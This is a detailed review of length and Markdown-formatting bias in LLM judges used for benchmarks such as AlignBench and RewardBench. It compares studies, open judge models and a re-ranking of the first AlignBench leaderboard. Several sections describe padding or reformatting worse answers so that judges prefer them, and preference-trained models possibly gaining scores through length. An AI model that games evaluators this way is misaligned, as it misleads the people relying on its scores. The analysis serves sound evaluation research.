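*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of added length on RewardBench, an English collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A large Qwen model rewrote only the worse answers, making them about twice as long. Both judges' error rates rose above the 50% expected from guessing, from 24.9% to 58.5% for a small Llama model and from 34.7% to 65.7% for a small Mistral model.

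Lai and colleagues then cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, and the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%, so the extra text must have caused most of the errors. However, the Qwen model may have added useful points while expanding the answers, not just padding. An answer that breaks off early is also easy to reject, which would make the effect of cutting look larger.

Judges can also make mistakes when the wrong answer is barely lengthened. In another test, Lai and colleagues rewrote incorrect answers to exploit ten other biases, such as a preference for novel information, which made the answers only 8.4% longer. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of these pairs, while Doubao-Seed-1.6, a Chinese model, did so in 20.4%. This shows how much judges can differ on the same material, but the rates do not describe ordinary use, because Lai and colleagues kept only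 pairs that another model had already judged incorrectly.

A judge's preference for padded answers can also depend on its prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) with a minimal prompt, but its preference for the longer version rose to +0.26 when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. It reached +0.28 when the judge also scored five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and saw each pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, +0.06 and +0.14 in the same three setups.

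With 50 pairs, each of these scores has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so the shifts could be partly due to chance. They still suggest that GPT-4o's neutrality under a minimal prompt may not carry over to AlignBench, whose judge also writes an analysis and scores individual criteria before giving an overall score.

GPT-4o's near-neutral result in English is also hard to reconcile with its 64-character gap in Chinese, where it was explicitly warned about length and did not have to write an analysis. The language could be responsible, but a simpler explanation is that longer Cheems answers often covered more points and were not padded copies of shorter ones. GPT-4o may give more weight to coverage than the annotators did. It would then favour longer answers more than they did, even with little or no bias towards pure filler.

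### Lists, headings and bold text

Chat models usually write lists, headings and bold text in Markdown, a notation that uses asterisks and hash signs. *Judging the Judges* tested formatting by giving each judge the same content in Markdown and in plain prose for 50 questions, showing each pair in both orders. The scores below are the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

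| Judge | Longer version | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, maths | Markdown, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

The Gemini and Claude judges favored Markdown far more strongly than filler, while Llama favored the two about equally. GPT-4o, which some Chinese researchers use as the judge on AlignBench, had the weakest overall preference for Markdown and tended to choose plain prose for creative writing. The results by topic are rough because each is based on only ten questions, but the difference between mathematics and creative writing is large for every judge except Llama.

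On AlignBench, formatting might therefore matter more in mathematics, which makes up a quarter of the total score, than in writing. The reference answer could reduce the effect by helping the judge spot wrong solutions, but when two models both solve a problem, the layout of the working is one of the few remaining differences between their answers.

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for Markdown is not necessarily a bias. *Judging the Judges* checked this by having its author and one volunteer choose between the two versions for 30 of the questions. They picked Markdown in 57% of cases. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it in 73% to 97% of cases, while GPT-4o picked it in 53%.

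This is the most direct comparison between judges and people on formatting, but it is very small. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Given the sample size alone, the average rate at which they pick Markdown could easily be 45% or 70%. A judge that picks Markdown 97% of the time almost certainly favors it more than these two readers do, but a judge that picks it 73% of the time may not. A study with a few hundred readers might also find that some groups prefer lists.

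Asking for a step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for Markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. However, the same instruction shifted Claude and GPT-4o towards longer answers. A benchmark designer who changes the prompt to reduce one bias should therefore measure the other again.

### When the worse answer looks better

A judge that always chooses Markdown when the content is equal may be using it only to break ties. To find out whether layout can outweigh quality, researchers have to give the better layout to the worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using pairs where people had already chosen the better answer. In their formatting test, a Gemini model stripped attractive layout from the better answer and added it to the worse one. In their length test, it shortened the better answer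 and lengthened the worse one. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Wrong after length change | Wrong after formatting change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | 42.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |

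Length did more damage than formatting for five of these seven judges, but formatting did more damage for six of the seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Neither bias is consistently larger.

Claude's results in the two studies suggest that formatting often works as a tie-breaker. Claude Sonnet 4 usually chose Markdown when the content was equal, but layout overturned only about a fifth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. These are different versions of Claude, so the comparison is loose. A tie-breaker has a large effect in pairwise scoring, where it can decide a close comparison, but it may have less effect on AlignBench, where a slight preference will often leave the whole-number mark unchanged.

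A judge may also change its verdict because it is inconsistent rather than biased. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, so its changes were mostly for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes were more evenly split, at 384 and 291. Some of Claude's 11% and 22% may therefore be due to inconsistency.

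The way Zhou and colleagues selected their pairs could have made the rates too low. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer, to make sure that the rewriting had not reversed which answer was better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the judges that most favored length and Markdown in *Judging the Judges*, so this filter probably removed some of the pairs in which a longer or better-formatted answer was most likely to sway a judge.

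### Do these results carry over to Chinese?

All of the Cheems data and a third of the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench are in Chinese. The tests by Lai and colleagues on RewardBench, the conversations in MTalk-Bench and the pairs in *Judging the Judges* are in English. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the biases they study with English examples and do not split their main results by language. Several of the judges they tested are Chinese models, but these may judge differently in Chinese than in English.

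The large-scale Chinese evidence on length does not control for content, and the controlled evidence is in English. These studies provide no Chinese evidence on formatting, because Wen and colleagues compared preferences for length and position but not for layout.

The effect of formatting could differ between Chinese and English. Chinese writers often number their points within ordinary paragraphs, with words such as 首先 ("first") and 其次 ("next"), so a plain answer can be well organised without Markdown. A judge that has learned to associate Markdown with quality might overlook that structure. But Chinese chat models also use Markdown heavily, and their users may have come to expect it. English results can't show which of these matters more.

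### A test that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would give the same Chinese content to judges and people in several versions. Researchers could start with answers to AlignBench prompts from several models, both good and bad ones, and prepare five versions of each:

- the original answer in plain prose
- the same answer padded to twice its length with restatements, a general introduction and a closing summary
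- the same answer in Markdown, with lists, headings and bold text
- the padded answer in Markdown
- the plain answer with one new, relevant and correct fact

The fourth version would show whether length and formatting reinforce each other, as they might if a long answer is easier to read as a list. The fifth is a control, because a judge should give padding less credit than a useful fact.

Before any grading, two Chinese readers who don't know the test's purpose should list the claims in each version. The researchers would drop any answer whose padded or formatted version gained or lost a claim. This check matters because language models often add information when asked only to expand a text. People would be safer than an LLM for listing the claims, since an LLM might share the biases under test.

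The judges would then score each version separately, using AlignBench's own prompt and reference answers. They should score each version more than once so that the researchers can tell bias from inconsistency. GPT-4o and one or two recent Chinese models are obvious choices for judges. A second round with pairwise scoring would show how much the results depend on seeing two versions side by side.

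People would use the same scale of 1 to 10. No reader should see two versions of the same answer, because the repetition would reveal the study's purpose. The panel should include ordinary users of Chinese chatbots as well as trained annotators, who may have learned to give padded answers lower scores. The study could show the reference answer to only half of the readers, since users at home don't have one. Readers should see the Markdown as a chat app displays it, with headings and bold type rather than asterisks.

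The marks would be used to calculate both the equal-content effect, which is the judge's average gain from padding or formatting, and the excess over readers, which is that gain minus the readers' average gain. The excess may depend on who the readers are. For example, if padding raised the marks given by the judge and by ordinary users by 0.5 points each but lowered those given by trained annotators by 0.3, the excess would be zero over ordinary users and 0.8 points over trained annotators.

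The test needs to be fairly large because the differences that matter on a leaderboard are small. If the judge's gain and the readers' average gain each vary across answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, measuring the excess to within 0.2 points would take about 430 answers. AlignBench's 683 prompts are enough for that overall, but its 75 writing prompts, with one answer each, would leave a margin of error of almost 0.5 points. Several answers per writing prompt would narrow it. With five readers per version, comparing only the original and padded versions of 430 answers would take 4,300 human ratings.

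## Do open judge models share the preference?

Some open judge models clearly prefer longer answers. Auto-J, an open judge model from 2023, reversed 73.8% of its correct verdicts when Zhou and colleagues shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, the highest rate among the 18 judges and reward models they tested. The main experiments on the best-known Chinese and bilingual judges include no such test, but there is reason to expect some length bias in them too, because most were trained on verdicts from GPT-4 or a large Qwen model.

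### Why researchers wanted an alternative to GPT-4

A laboratory that uses GPT-4 to grade every intermediate version of a model pays each time. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) says the cost can be prohibitive for research that needs frequent evaluation. *CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) adds unstable access and the risk of data leaks, since every answer goes to another company's servers. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company can change the model, so a later run may not reproduce an earlier score.

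Researchers can also measure an open judge's length bias once and rely on the result as long as they keep the same weights and prompt. But open judges have not entirely replaced GPT models. COIG-P and TaP, two Chinese data projects from 2025, still used GPT-4o to grade AlignBench answers.

### CritiqueLLM, a small judge taught by GPT-4

Ke and colleagues built CritiqueLLM to grade answers like those in AlignBench. They started from ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese chat model with about 6 billion parameters. To create the training data, GPT-4 first graded answers from ten models, using a checked GPT-4 answer as the reference. GPT-4 then rewrote its critiques for pairwise scoring and for grading without a reference. Fine-tuning on about 36,000 of these examples taught the small model to write similar critiques and verdicts.

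This kind of training can pass on a length bias. If GPT-4 gives padded answers an extra point, the student predicts GPT-4's scores better by learning to add that point, and nothing in the data marks it as an error. The student's bias could be stronger than its teacher's, because a small model may lack the knowledge to check a historical claim but can easily detect that one answer has more examples.

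On AlignBench, CritiqueLLM's scores had a sample-level correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.629 for GPT-4. When Ke and colleagues compared whole models by average score, the correlation was 0.995 for both judges. They did not test for length bias. In their limitations section, they discuss only one bias, a judge's preference for answers from its own base model. In their pairwise prompt, they warn GPT-4 about the order of the answers but not about their length.

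In one of their examples, GPT-4 and CritiqueLLM both suggested additions to an answer, and neither suggested cuts. The user asked for 枯藤老树昏鸦 ("withered vines, old trees, crows at dusk"), a famous line of Yuan dynasty verse, to be expanded into a passage about loneliness. The answer is about 480 characters long and keeps returning to the same feeling. A human rater gave it 3 out of 5. GPT-4 gave it 9 out of 10 and suggested more sensory description. CritiqueLLM gave it 7, criticized the ending as too cheerful for the request, and marked it down for lack of richness, recommending more discussion of loneliness and how to live with it.

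In one example, CritiqueLLM's score was closer to the human rater's than GPT-4's score was, so CritiqueLLM does not simply copy GPT-4, its teacher model. In a second example, about whether AI could become conscious, CritiqueLLM preferred the longer of two answers because that answer gave more background, and the human rater agreed.

The critiques may also make answers longer. When ChatGPT revised its answers using CritiqueLLM's critiques, GPT-4's average mark rose from 7.00 to 7.38 on open-ended questions and from 5.82 to 6.76 on professional knowledge, but fell slightly in mathematics and logical reasoning. Ke and colleagues do not report how long the revised answers were, so some of the gain could come from GPT-4's bias toward detailed answers.

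### Auto-J and its hidden criteria

Li, Sun and colleagues trained Auto-J on 4,396 GPT-4 judgments of English answers. They gave GPT-4 written criteria for each kind of request. A plan, for example, should offer rich and detailed information unless the user asks for a short answer, and its layout is "encouraged to use headings, bullet points, lists, tables". They then left the criteria out of Auto-J's training prompts, so the model had to learn them from GPT-4's verdicts. Users therefore can't see from Auto-J's prompt that it learned to favor detail and lists.

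They also discarded pairwise judgments in which GPT-4 disagreed with existing human labels. This should have removed some of GPT-4's excess preference for length, but not any preference that the human labellers shared.

Auto-J critiqued a short answer about grilling salmon that gives the heat, the cooking time for each side and a way to tell when the fish is done. It rated the answer 5 out of 10, and its critique lists specific cooking times and details on how to tell when the salmon is cooked as missing. The other listed omissions are the type of salmon, cited sources, questions about the user's grill and advice on fish that sticks. Li, Sun and colleagues present this as a good critique because it considers a novice's needs, but many cooks would probably have been happy with the short answer.

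Their main experiments measure position bias but not length bias, so the best available figure is the 73.8% from Zhou and colleagues, which is for the original 13-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues also tested three other open judges trained specifically for grading. Length reversed 59.1% of correct verdicts for JudgeLM-7B, 51.2% for Prometheus-7B and 23.9% for Selene-1-Mini. The range suggests that a model can be trained to judge without developing a strong length bias. It is unclear how much of Auto-J's bias came from GPT-4, because the test included neither GPT-4 nor the Llama 2 model from which Auto-J was trained.

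The bilingual Auto-J is a separate 6-billion-parameter model. According to its public repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), it was trained on the original English judgments and a Chinese translation of them by GPT-3.5. Any preference for detail in the English judgments would carry over, and the training data included no Chinese readers' preferences to correct it. In comparisons that allowed ties, the model agreed with human labels 49.4% of the time on the translated test set and 53.5% on the English one.

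Ke and colleagues found that the bilingual model's scores for AlignBench answers, given without references, had a correlation of only 0.044 with human ratings, compared with 0.366 for CritiqueLLM and 0.523 for GPT-4. The bilingual model's length bias is unknown, but its near-zero correlation shows that it was a poor judge of these answers.

### What CompassJudger-1 learned about length

Cao and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted one open judge that could follow the instructions of many benchmarks. They trained CompassJudger-1 from Qwen2.5 models in four sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The final training set has about 900,000 examples, drawn from a pool of about two million.

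Only one part of the pool is named for length, a set of about 600 pairs called LengthControl. All the pairs are in English, and Cao and colleagues do not explain how they made them. If each pair appeared once, the set would make up less than 0.1% of the training data. It could still affect the judge, but it is very small compared with the hundreds of thousands of other verdicts, which may favour long answers.

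The pool also contains 8,000 English pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the worse answer has a serious error but looks attractive. These pairs might also reduce length bias, though Zhou and colleagues found little benefit when they trained a Qwen2.5-7B judge with OffsetBias. The 12 biases they tested reversed 20.5% of that judge's correct verdicts, compared with 20.7% for a judge trained without data aimed at bias. The two judges were trained by different methods, so the comparison is not exact.

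CompassJudger-1's training data also includes explanations written by a model. Many of the pairs that Cao and colleagues collected had only a verdict, so they prompted the model to compare the answers and explain its choice. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", which Zheng and colleagues had used for MT-bench. It also tells the model to consider depth and level of detail, which longer answers usually have more of, so the model has to reward detail while ignoring length. GPT-4o's verdicts in the Cheems data favoured longer Chinese answers despite a similar instruction, so this one probably did not remove the preference.

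### AlignBench without its references

Cao and colleagues also built JudgerBench, a test for judges that includes 100 AlignBench questions. They switched these questions from pointwise to pairwise scoring because the reference answers were out of date. The change is reasonable, since an outdated reference can make a judge penalise a correct answer.

Pairwise comparison may give length more influence, since a slight preference can decide a close call. Without a reference answer, the judge also has to rely on its own knowledge to catch false details in a long answer. A judge's results on this version are therefore weak evidence of its length bias under AlignBench's original scoring.

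The answers come from ten models of similar ability, and GPT-4o's verdicts count as correct. Another part of JudgerBench uses human votes from CompassArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The Chinese section has roughly 750 votes. Cao and colleagues added cases in which the shorter answer won, so that a judge could not do well just by choosing the longer one.

| Judge | Agreement with Chinese voters | Agreement with GPT-4o on AlignBench |
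|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.0% | 87.8% |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| CompassJudger-1-14B | 61.5% | 83.9% |
| CompassJudger-1-7B | 58.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 77.7% |

Cao and colleagues compared the average scores of the ten models and found a correlation of 0.973 between the 32B judge and GPT-4o on AlignBench. They conclude that CompassJudger-1 can replace GPT-4o on common benchmarks of this kind. That is fair if the goal is to reproduce GPT-4o's scores, but doing so would also reproduce GPT-4o's biases.

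### Why agreement with GPT-4o cannot reveal its bias

Suppose Chinese readers would give four models average scores of 7.0, 7.2, 7.4 and 7.6. The first and third write long answers, and GPT-4o adds half a point to each, so its scores are 7.5, 7.2, 7.9 and 7.6. Ranking judges by their correlation with GPT-4o would then put a judge that copies its scores exactly, bias included (correlation 1), far above one that matches the readers exactly (0.45).

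A correlation of 0.973 is therefore compatible with CompassJudger-1 having the same length bias as GPT-4o, but it does not prove that the bias is there. GPT-4o might have little bias on these answers, or the ten models might write answers of similar length. Cao and colleagues do not report the answer lengths.

GPT-4o agreed with Chinese voters in 60.8% of cases, where guessing between two answers would give 50%, which is a reason for caution about using it as the standard. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with GPT-4o more often than CompassJudger-1-32B did, but agreed with the voters slightly less often. With about 750 votes, each judge's rate of agreement with the voters has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, too large to show which of the top judges agrees with them most.

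### Why accuracy on human votes does not isolate length

Human votes are a better standard, and they are more useful when they include cases where the shorter answer won. But a single accuracy figure doesn't separate length bias from other causes of error. Suppose the shorter answer won 300 of 750 votes. One judge might agree with 75% of the votes for the longer answer and 40% of the votes for the shorter one, while another might agree with 61% of each. Both have an overall accuracy of 61%, but the first heavily favours longer answers.

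Cao and colleagues do not say how many examples they added in which the shorter answer won, or how accurate the judges were on them. Splitting the existing results by which answer was longer would be an easy improvement. Comparing several judges on the same votes would then show which favour long answers most.

The results by topic suggest that the judges do worse where taste matters most. In Chinese role play, GPT-4o agreed with 51% of the votes and CompassJudger-1-32B with 53%. The figures were 53% and 52% in casual chat, and 67% and 71% in mathematics. These numbers are rough because each topic had perhaps 75 votes, and length is only one possible reason for the disagreements.

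In the length test by Zhou and colleagues, a judge's accuracy could be a poor guide to how much length affected its verdicts. Auto-J chose the better answer in 73.5% of the original pairs and Qwen3-8B in 72.5%. After the change in length, Auto-J reversed 73.8% of its correct verdicts, while Qwen3-8B reversed only 41.2%.

### CompassJudger-2 and judges that reason first

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor trained to reason before giving a verdict. The model analyses what the user wants, lists the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, and then chooses between them. For the training data, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to generate several such analyses of each pair and kept those whose verdict matched the known label.

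This filter can remove a verdict that Qwen got wrong because of length bias, but it cannot correct the label. If the original labellers preferred a padded answer, the filter keeps the analyses that favour that answer.

The closest thing to a length test in their main experiments is a sentence added to the judge's prompt, which says that users prefer more detailed answers and that the judge should look for more comprehensive information when both answers are correct. This addition lowered the accuracy of RISE-Judge-32B, another judge based on Qwen2.5, by 10.67% on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, an English test. It affected CompassJudger-2 less.

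That is useful evidence of stability, but it does not show that CompassJudger-2 lacks a length bias. A judge that already rewarded detail as much as the new sentence requires would also give the same verdicts with or without that sentence. To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to change the answers and keep the prompt fixed.

Their new benchmark, JudgerBenchV2, covers requests in Chinese and English and replaces GPT-4o as the standard with the majority verdict of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Using three judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it does not remove a preference that all three share and can even strengthen it. If each judge independently picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time, the majority picks it 72% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reversed some of its correct verdicts in the length test by Zhou and colleagues.

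Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps judges resist bias, which holds for their average over 12 biases, but the evidence on length alone is mixed. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reversed a larger share of their correct verdicts than Kimi K2 did, a chat model that does not reason at length before answering. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning before the verdict may help a judge detect padding, or it may give the judge more chances to list what the shorter answer left out.

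### Training a judge to resist padding

Developers can also train open judges directly against these biases. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes training them on answers that look better but fail to follow the instruction, which greatly reduced bias on the paper's test.

Zhou and colleagues did something similar for 12 biases, including length. They had GPT-4o write flawed answers with features such as extra length or attractive formatting, and trained a Qwen2.5-7B judge to prefer better answers over these. The biases reversed 26.9% of the judge's correct verdicts before training and 10.8% afterwards. The same training without the special examples lowered the figure only to 20.7%. When GPT-4o's written reasoning was left out at the start of the training, the figure was 14.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues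 do not give a separate result for length in this experiment.

The trained judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% after the biases were added, whereas a judge that ignored the biases should do about equally well on both. In the length examples used for training and testing, the extra length was always in the worse answer, so the judge could gain accuracy by marking down long answers in general. Such a judge might mark down a Chinese essay that needs its length. Adding pairs in which the longer answer is better because it covers more would show whether the judge has learned to recognise padding or just to prefer short answers.

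## How much can length change a model's score and rank?

Answer length could plausibly account for about 0.2 points of a model's total AlignBench score. That is enough to move a model a few places among close competitors, but not to move a weak model to the top. The estimate is rough because it relies on category scores and average lengths rather than an experiment that changes only length. The most useful figures come from a Chinese laboratory that published its models' answer lengths alongside their AlignBench scores.

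### ChatGLM before and after preference training

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained their ChatGLM models on human preferences. The researchers started from two SFT models, with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and trained each separately with DPO and with PPO. The judge was gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 used for AlignBench's first ranking. They measured length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

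| Model | Average length (tokens) | AlignBench total | Gain over SFT | Part of gain from writing, open-ended questions and role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B SFT | 255.3 | 4.58 | – | – |
| 6B DPO | 427.5 (+67%) | 4.80 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 6B PPO | 237.4 (−7%) | 4.90 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 32B SFT | 305.6 | 6.37 | – | – |
| 32B DPO | 410.9 (+34%) | 6.68 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 32B PPO | 379.6 (+24%) | 6.75 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

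The last column follows from the category scores, since each of the three categories counts for a twelfth of the total. For the 32B DPO model, writing rose by 0.52 points, open-ended questions by 1.21 and role play by 0.79:

(0.52 + 1.21 + 0.79) / 12 = 0.21

These three categories therefore account for about two thirds of the DPO model's gain and a little under half of the PPO model's. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may partly explain the higher scores in creative writing.

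The paper reports that the 32B models' answers were 32.6% and 22.9% longer, but its own token counts give increases of 34% and 24%. The discrepancy hardly matters, and the printed percentages may come from an earlier measurement, since they would fit an SFT average of about 309 or 310 tokens. The paper also says that all the models produced longer answers than the SFT model, although the 6B PPO model's answers were shorter. This mistake is more serious because it hides the best evidence in the table that length alone doesn't explain the results.

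### Gains without longer answers

The 6B PPO model gained 0.32 points while its answers became 7% shorter. Most of the gain came from mathematics (0.22) and professional knowledge (0.09), with very little from the three open-ended categories. Preference training can evidently raise an AlignBench score without making answers longer on average. Hou and colleagues do not report length by category, so answers may have become longer in some categories and shorter in others.

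They also point out that PPO beat DPO with shorter answers, and conclude that it produces better answers with less redundancy. PPO did have the higher total score at both model sizes. But in the three open-ended categories, where length is most likely to sway the judge, DPO had the higher average (8.16 against 8.02 at 32B, and 6.93 against 6.71 at 6B). PPO's higher totals came from the other categories, mainly logical reasoning at 32B, so they are compatible with a judge that rewards length in open-ended answers. The 6B writing scores don't fit this pattern, because PPO scored higher than DPO (7.13 against 6.85).

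Extra length is also a poor predictor of how much a score rises. The 6B DPO model added 172 tokens per answer and gained an average of 0.40 points in the open-ended categories, while the 32B DPO model added only 105 tokens and gained 0.84 points. A small model may fill the extra space with repetition or mistakes that GPT-4 penalizes.

Preference training might also favour these categories for reasons unrelated to length. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences depend more on style and formatting than on deep reasoning, and that a reward model trained on them therefore helps most with creative tasks. Like ChatGLM, DeepSeek-67B-Chat, another model in their comparison, made much of its gain in these three categories, which contributed 0.12 of the 0.26 points it gained from DPO.

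### What the human raters preferred

Human raters also preferred the 32B PPO model to its SFT version. Hou and colleagues tested the two on 400 Chinese prompts, 50 for each of eight task types, with two annotators per prompt. The PPO answer won 30% of the comparisons and the SFT answer 15%. The other 55% were ties, because annotators were allowed to call ties freely so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

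Five of the eight tasks have a close counterpart on AlignBench:

| Task | Change in AlignBench score, SFT to PPO | PPO wins minus SFT wins, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.47 | +32 points |
| Role play | +0.58 | +26 points |
| Knowledge | −0.20 | +22 points |
| Mathematics | −0.02 | +2 points |
| Logical reasoning | +0.60 | +4 points |

The raters clearly shared GPT-4's preference in writing and role play, so length alone is unlikely to explain its scores there. On logical reasoning, GPT-4 gave the PPO model a large gain where the raters saw little improvement, and on knowledge they disagreed about whether the model got better or worse. However, GPT-4 and the raters judged different prompts, and with only 50 per task, each difference in the human results has a margin of error of 15 to 20 points.

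The largest AlignBench gain was 1.05 points, on open-ended questions. This gain has no clear counterpart in the human test, so it is unknown whether the raters would have agreed with it.

The human result also can't rule out length as a cause, since the raters may have preferred longer answers too. Hou and colleagues list a human inclination towards longer, well-structured responses among the biases in their preference data.

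Because there were many ties, GPT-4 could also have favoured length more than the raters did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, looked at pairs that annotators had rated as ties but for which the judge chose a winner. The judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of them, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The preference for length also varied by judge, with GPT-4o-mini favouring longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Qwen2.5-7B favouring them slightly less than people did.

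Suppose a pairwise judge agreed with Hou and colleagues' raters whenever they had a preference, but had to pick a winner when they called a tie. If it split the ties evenly, the PPO model would win 57.5% of all comparisons. If the PPO answer was always the longer one and the judge chose it in 68.7% of the ties, the PPO model would win 67.8%, about ten points more. The effect could be smaller with AlignBench's pointwise scoring.

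### Removing the open-ended gains

Even if length caused every point the ChatGLM models gained in the three open-ended categories, removing those gains would leave the 32B PPO model at 6.57 and the DPO model at 6.47, against 6.37 for the SFT model. The order of the three would not change, and both forms of preference training would still appear to help.

Comparisons with other developers' models are more fragile. The 32B PPO model scores 6.75, just ahead of the DPO version of DeepSeek-67B-Chat at 6.69. Removing about a third of the PPO model's open-ended gain would erase that lead. This adjusts only the PPO model's score, though, and DeepSeek's model may also have benefited from length.

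The 0.18 points is also not a strict upper limit for the PPO model. Its improvement in logical reasoning contributed another 0.15 to the total, and GPT-4 may have given some of that for longer explanations, though it may equally have rewarded better reasoning. The averages can't separate these possibilities, but the scores and lengths of individual answers would help.

### Recalculating the first AlignBench ranking

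The first AlignBench ranking covers 17 models but gives no answer lengths. Removing the open-ended categories would still show how much the order depends on them. If the order barely changed, a length bias confined to those categories could not have affected it much.

chatglm-turbo is in third place, 0.16 points ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. It scores higher on open-ended questions (by 0.87), writing (0.74) and role play (0.48), which together add 0.17 to its total. If the two models had equal scores in these categories, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 would be ahead by about 0.01.

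Baidu's erniebot-3.5 also beats gpt-3.5-turbo, by 0.06 points, but these categories contribute less than 0.01 points of that lead. It comes mainly from questions on Chinese language and culture.

Leaving out the three categories for every model, and keeping the relative weights of the others, gives the following order:

| Model | Published total | Published rank | Rank without the three categories |
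|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 8.01 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 7.53 | 2 | 2 |
| chatglm-turbo | 6.24 | 3 | 5 |
| erniebot-3.5 | 6.14 | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 6.08 | 5 | 4 |
| chatglm-pro | 5.83 | 6 | 7 |
| spark_desk_v2 | 5.74 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 5.72 | 8 | 6 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 5.25 | 9 | 9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4.97 | 10 | 11 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 4.97 | 11 | 13 |
| InternLM-20B | 4.96 | 12 | 12 |
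| Qwen-7B-Chat | 4.91 | 13 | 10 |

Eleven of the 17 models change rank, none by more than three places. Among the four weakest, only the 15th and 16th swap places. Both Qwen models rise, and Qwen-7B-Chat goes from last to first in a group of four whose published totals are within 0.06 points of each other.

Removing any part of a benchmark will reorder models with nearly equal scores. Leaving out the other three language categories instead reorders only the models in third to fifth place, although it nearly closes the gap between chatglm-pro and spark_desk_v2. The open-ended categories therefore affected this ranking more than the factual language categories did, although the two groups have the same weight.

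This is a sensitivity check and does not prove that length caused any of the differences. It removes real skill at writing and giving advice along with any bias. If length explained only half of chatglm-turbo's advantage in these categories, it would still rank third.

Chance could also explain some of the close results. If the difference between two models' marks on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between their totals has a margin of error of about 0.17. On that assumption, chatglm-turbo's lead over gpt-3.5-turbo would be uncertain even with an unbiased judge.

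### Richness and correctness in the two GPT-4 models

The two GPT-4 models keep their ranks, but the gap between them shrinks. The newer one, gpt-4-1106-preview, leads by 0.48 points, and half of that lead (0.24 points) comes from the three open-ended categories. Even if length explained all of that half, the newer model would still be clearly ahead.

GPT-4's marks on individual criteria show a similar imbalance. The newer model leads by 1.18 points on richness but only 0.33 on correctness. Longer, more detailed answers could produce that pattern, but so could better writing, and the newer model also leads by 1.07 on creativity. The richness and correctness averages cover different prompts.

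The newer model's clarity score rose slightly, from 8.97 to 9.12. Clarity is the criterion that includes concise language, so the score might have fallen if the model had simply become wordier. The rise is mild evidence against padding, though not for the open-ended categories, where GPT-4 doesn't score clarity.

The comparison between chatglm-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo is more suspicious. A model listed as chatglm3-turbo, which appears to be the same ChatGLM model, leads gpt-3.5-turbo by 0.90 on richness but trails it by 0.09 on correctness. It also leads by 0.41 on user satisfaction, so GPT-4 rated its answers as better at meeting users' needs. Human ratings would be needed to check whether readers agree.

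### How large a bonus would change a ranking?

Because the three open-ended categories make up a quarter of the total, a lead disappears when the judge has overrated the leader there by four times the lead:

bonus needed = lead / 0.25

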